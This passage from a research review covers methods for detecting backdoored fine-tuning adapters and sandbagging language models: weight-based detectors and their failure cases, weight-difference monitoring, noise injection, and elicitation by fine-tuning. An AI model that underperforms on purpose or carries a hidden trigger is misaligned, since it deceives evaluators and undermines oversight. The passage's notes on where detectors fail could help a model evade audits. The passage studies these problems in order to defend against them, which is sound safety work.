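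Their detector made no mistakes on 100 test adapters for each of three model families, but only 50 adapters per family were clean, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6%. The test adapters had the same two types of trigger as those used to fit the detector. Each family needed its own detector, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade it.

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors work on unfamiliar planted behaviour by fitting them to one type of tampering and trying them on three others. A version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. This version used five numbers per adapter instead of 20, so the full method might have done better.

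Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, calculates its statistics separately for every attention head in every layer. It had an average AUROC of 0.87 in the same test. When they fitted it to three types of tampering and tested it on the fourth, the average rose to 0.94. Learning from more varied examples evidently helped, but some unfamiliar cases still defeated it:

| What the detector had not seen | AUROC of Z-PEFT |
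|---|---|
| Nothing new except the individual adapters | 0.999 |
| One of four types of tampering (average) | 0.94 |
| Another type, from a different dataset | 0.64 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 0.26 |

An AUROC of 0.26 means a clean AdaLoRA adapter usually scored as more suspicious than a tampered one. Reversing the scores would have given 0.74, but, as with the spectral norm, an analyst would need labelled examples to know whether to reverse them.

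*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that a weight-based detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 on a larger base model, while a detector that runs the model carried over without adjustment.

These detectors could still be useful for screening. Z-PEFT took 31 minutes to process 850 adapters and fit its formula, so a repository could use it to decide which adapters to test first. An adapter with a low suspicion score might still contain a new kind of planted behaviour.

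### Comparing a model with its base

Someone who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can examine what fine-tuning changed without labelled examples. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. They take 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. As the model runs, they measure how closely its internal states line up with each direction, and flag any input that pushes a measurement outside its previous range.

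The directions come from the weights alone, but the monitoring requires running the model. It also raises many false alarms at first, because almost every input sets a new record in some direction. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum in a given direction is 1/n, and the chance of a new minimum is the same. For t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

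2t / n.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may set records in many directions at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on nine set-ups with planted behaviour. It flagged 93% to 100% of the responses in which the trigger was present, and less than 1% of ordinary responses. The method is unusually good at detecting triggers that nobody knew about, but it can detect a trigger only when someone uses it.

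The researchers also tested three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of certain topics (unlearning). The method detected between 36% and 95% of questions on those topics. In some cases the researchers could also use the directions to restore part of the missing knowledge, so training had suppressed that part without erasing it. This is some of the best evidence that the weights can help an analyst find a suppressed ability, although the researchers still had to run the model to confirm that the ability was there.

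Zhong and Raghunathan used the same approach to study what developers had emphasised when fine-tuning popular models. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked some of these findings against the models' behaviour and, for one model, its public training data.

Comparing fine-tuned weights with the base model's reveals only what fine-tuning changed, and Diff Interpretation Tuning has the same limit. If a base model could already translate Portuguese and nobody had noticed, the ability wouldn't appear in the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried analysing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

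### Adding noise to the weights

None of these methods measures how well a model would perform if it stopped holding back. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, try to measure this by adding small random numbers to the weights and repeating the test. This noise usually makes a model worse, but if the model is holding back, the noise may disrupt whatever causes that before it damages the ability, and the score may rise.

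They tried about 100 noise levels, five times each, and calculated the improvement ratio

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with noise. A model that rises from 30% to 45% has a ratio of 1.5. For models performing normally, the ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14. For underperforming models, they were between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was 96.2% accurate on models it had not been fitted to.

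A ratio slightly above 1 doesn't mean much, because the best of 500 noisy scores will often beat the original score by luck. The lowest ratio for an underperforming model was only just above the highest for a normal one. But most ratios for underperforming models were much higher, which luck can't easily explain.

In the most realistic case, the set-up gave Mistral Large, a language model with about 120 billion weights, a reason to do badly without telling it to. It solved 20 of 30 maths problems. Two versions with noise added to their weights solved all 30, so the model clearly could solve the other ten. This is only one case, and the problems were school-level.

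In most of the experiments, including the one with Mistral Large, the reason for underperforming was in the prompt. The weights were the same whether or not the model underperformed, so no weights-only detector could have distinguished the two cases. At most, a weights-only method could have estimated the model's true ability, which would have been enough to show that a low score was misleading.

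To use noise injection, an analyst needs permission to change the weights but never has to look at their values. The method also takes about 500 runs of the test, which is practical for multiple-choice questions, but repeating OpenAI's 41-hour browser test 500 times, one run after another, would take more than two years. Tice and colleagues add that noise may work less well on harder tasks, which may depend on more fragile skills.

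### Exposing an ability by training

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to bring out an ability. If a model starts solving a whole class of problems after training on one or two examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this and other methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five language models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Another team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

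The second team judged only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours of reading outputs, trying prompts and examining internal states, and it wrongly accused all three honest ones. It then spent another 80 person-hours with permission to train the models. This time it caught an underperforming model that it had missed before, but it still judged only two of the five correctly.

Training restored performance much better than the team's score suggests. The researchers trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question, which brought out the full performance of both underperforming models. For one of them, the researchers confirmed this only after the exercise, because the team had run out of time. The team that prepared the models could switch their full performance back on, so everyone could later check how much each had underperformed.

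Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test, so the team continued to suspect it of holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore separate elicitation (recovering a model's true performance) from detection (deciding whether the model was holding back). An honest model's improvement is a false alarm for detection, but it helps in estimating capability because it suggests that the first score was too low.

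It is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from learning something new. On a cybersecurity test, a model that had been underperforming by 13 points gained about 35 from training. The other 22 points must have come from new learning or from an ability that nobody had elicited. On a test of noughts and crosses, nearly every model reached almost 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. A single answer to a science question doesn't contain the answers to the other questions, so a large gain on a science test is much better evidence of an existing ability.

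Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from a test before relying on its result. But the examples have to come from the right task. General training against refusals had no effect on the underperforming models, and examples from other tasks didn't expose a model that held back on only one task. In this form, the method also needs correct answers for the model to copy, which could be a problem for abilities beyond those of human experts.

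Both underperforming models came from the same base model, and people had trained them to underperform. A model that developed this behaviour without such training might be easier or harder to correct. After the exercise, Taylor and colleagues also examined fuzzing, which adds noise to a model. They concluded that, with great effort, fuzzing might have nearly matched the results of training, but with false alarms.

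Every method in the study involved running the models. For withheld abilities, a weights-only estimate would therefore need some advantage over training a model on one example and testing it again. It would be most useful where no good example exists, or where there are too many models to train.

### What cryptography rules out

Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient detector of planted behaviour can always work, even with the full weights. *Weight Oracles* cites a related result that a model can have behaviour no efficient method can bring out by running it, so testing has a similar limit.

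Both limits concern models deliberately built to defeat analysis. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for having weights that are hard to read, so a method could fail on these deliberately built models and still work on nearly all ordinary ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether any method does work on ordinary models, but nearly all detection experiments so far have used models that people altered on purpose.

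A direct experiment would use pairs of ordinary models with the same low score on some task. An analyst given only the weights would predict which model in each pair had more of the ability. The researchers would then train both models on the same few examples and test them again. If the analyst usually picked the model that improved more, the weights would have revealed an ability that the first test missed.
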